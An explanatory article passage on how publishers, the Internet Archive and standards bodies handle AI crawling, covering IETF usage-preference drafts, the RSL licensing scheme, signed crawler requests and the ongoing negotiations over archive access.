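Robots.txt lets a site refuse a particular crawler, but it has no standard way to allow copying for one purpose and refuse it for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to add one. With the wording in its current drafts, the landfill paper could put this in its robots.txt file:

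```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The first two lines let every crawler fetch every page, and in the third the paper asks them not to use the pages for AI training. An archive could save the landfill story without going against the paper's wishes.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses that a site can allow or refuse: training a model that generates content, and search, meaning services that direct people to the original page. AI summaries don't count as search, and looking up a story to answer a question isn't training. A newspaper could therefore refuse both uses without saying whether a chatbot may read and summarise its story. Chatbots now fetch a lot of news this way, so many publishers will find the vocabulary too limited.

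It doesn't have a category for preservation either. That suits archives fairly well, because a site that refuses both uses hasn't refused archiving. But in the December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson (2025) listed preservation among the priorities that could justify ignoring a site's preferences, and gave the example of a cultural heritage organisation improving access to old web collections. The August 2026 version leaves out the list and takes no position on when ignoring a preference is justified, so archives have lost some support. This could matter to a library that wants to train a model to write descriptions of its saved pages.

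The standard was still unfinished in August 2026. After an earlier attempt to agree on a text failed, the group's chairs decided to pare back the disputed terms and aim for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to a summary of an IETF meeting. The group had planned to submit the vocabulary for approval that August, but the version from 19 August carries a warning that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and even a finished standard wouldn't force anyone to comply.

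EFF objects to how companies are using the standards process. Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, EFF lawyer Tori Noble accused some of trying to "embed their business models into internet standards". She argues that automated access is a central benefit of an open internet and that journalists, security researchers and archives depend on it. She accepts that AI bots can strain websites and that many of the publishers' economic worries are understandable.

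Her criticism applies only partly to the August draft, which lets a site refuse AI training without shutting out archives. But the draft is also meant for countries where stating a preference creates a legal obligation. If European courts treated "train-ai=n" as binding, it would restrict what researchers there can do, even though the technical standard makes compliance voluntary.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) goes further by attaching a licence to a site. A group of web publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December. A line in robots.txt points crawlers to a file that lists which uses the site allows and what it charges for them. A news site could let search engines in for free and ask AI developers to pay for each page or each answer. It could also give archives free permission.

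Mike Masnick warned on the podcast that what he called toll booths could make archives pay before they copy anything. RSL doesn't require that, but a chain that applied one price list to two hundred sites might charge archives by default. The licence file doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it, so a publisher also needs a hard block, with exceptions for companies that have agreed to its terms.

Such exceptions work only if the server can identify the crawler. Anyone can write a crawler that calls itself archive.org_bot. Checking its network address helps, but addresses change and several services may share them. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that an IETF group took up in 2025, uses cryptographic signatures. The Archive would keep a secret key, publish a matching public key, and have its crawler sign each request. The newspaper's server would check the signature against the public key. An impostor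 couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cloudflare and OpenAI began using the method in 2025, before it had become a standard.

Signed crawler requests would remove a practical excuse for refusing the Archive, since a newspaper could let in the real crawler and nobody else. They could also hurt small archives if large sites started refusing every unsigned request, because a volunteer project or a university researcher might then need a signature and an agreement with each site just to open public pages.

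None of these proposals fully solves proxy scraping. They let a newspaper identify visitors to its site or state its preferences to them, but an AI company that opens a snapshot visits the Archive instead.

The Archive could partly fix this by passing on the newspaper's preferences. A site can send its preference with each page as well as in robots.txt, and the Wayback Machine already stores the technical information that arrives with a page. If the original landfill story carried "train-ai=n", the Archive could attach it to the snapshot. Under Keller and Thomson's rules, a refusal takes priority over a conflicting preference, so a general invitation from the Archive to crawl its files wouldn't cancel the newspaper's refusal. Dishonest scrapers would ignore this too, but a company that did so would find it harder to claim it hadn't known about the refusal.

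### Talks between the Archive and publishers

The Archive and publishers are talking but have said little about what they are discussing. Graham told Deck and Tameez in May that the Archive was "in conversation with many publishers". He had visited the offices of The New York Times a few weeks before the podcast but didn't say whether he had gone to negotiate.

No publisher appears to have announced that it has let the Archive's crawlers back in. The Internet Archive's *FAQ*, last updated in late June, describes working with publishers to balance preservation and access but doesn't mention any site that has lifted its restrictions, though the Archive would have good reason to publicise one. The clearest public example of a compromise is still the Guardian's arrangement, which began as a new restriction.

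Fight for the Future complains in its petition that "it shouldn’t be this hard to find a way to independently preserve the news." A publisher could admit the Archive's crawler on condition that new copies stay closed while the originals are online, and the Archive could let outside auditors test its defences against scraping. Agreeing on such a deal is difficult because the Archive wants people to be able to read its copies, and some publishers think even a small risk to their AI licences is too much.

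Both sides would be worse off if people turned to archives that don't negotiate. Albert warned that making preservation difficult for large, open institutions leaves more of it to smaller ones with different practices. Some of those do excellent work quietly, but Albert also cited archive.is, which people often use to get around paywalls and which had allegedly used visitors' browsers to attack a critic's website.
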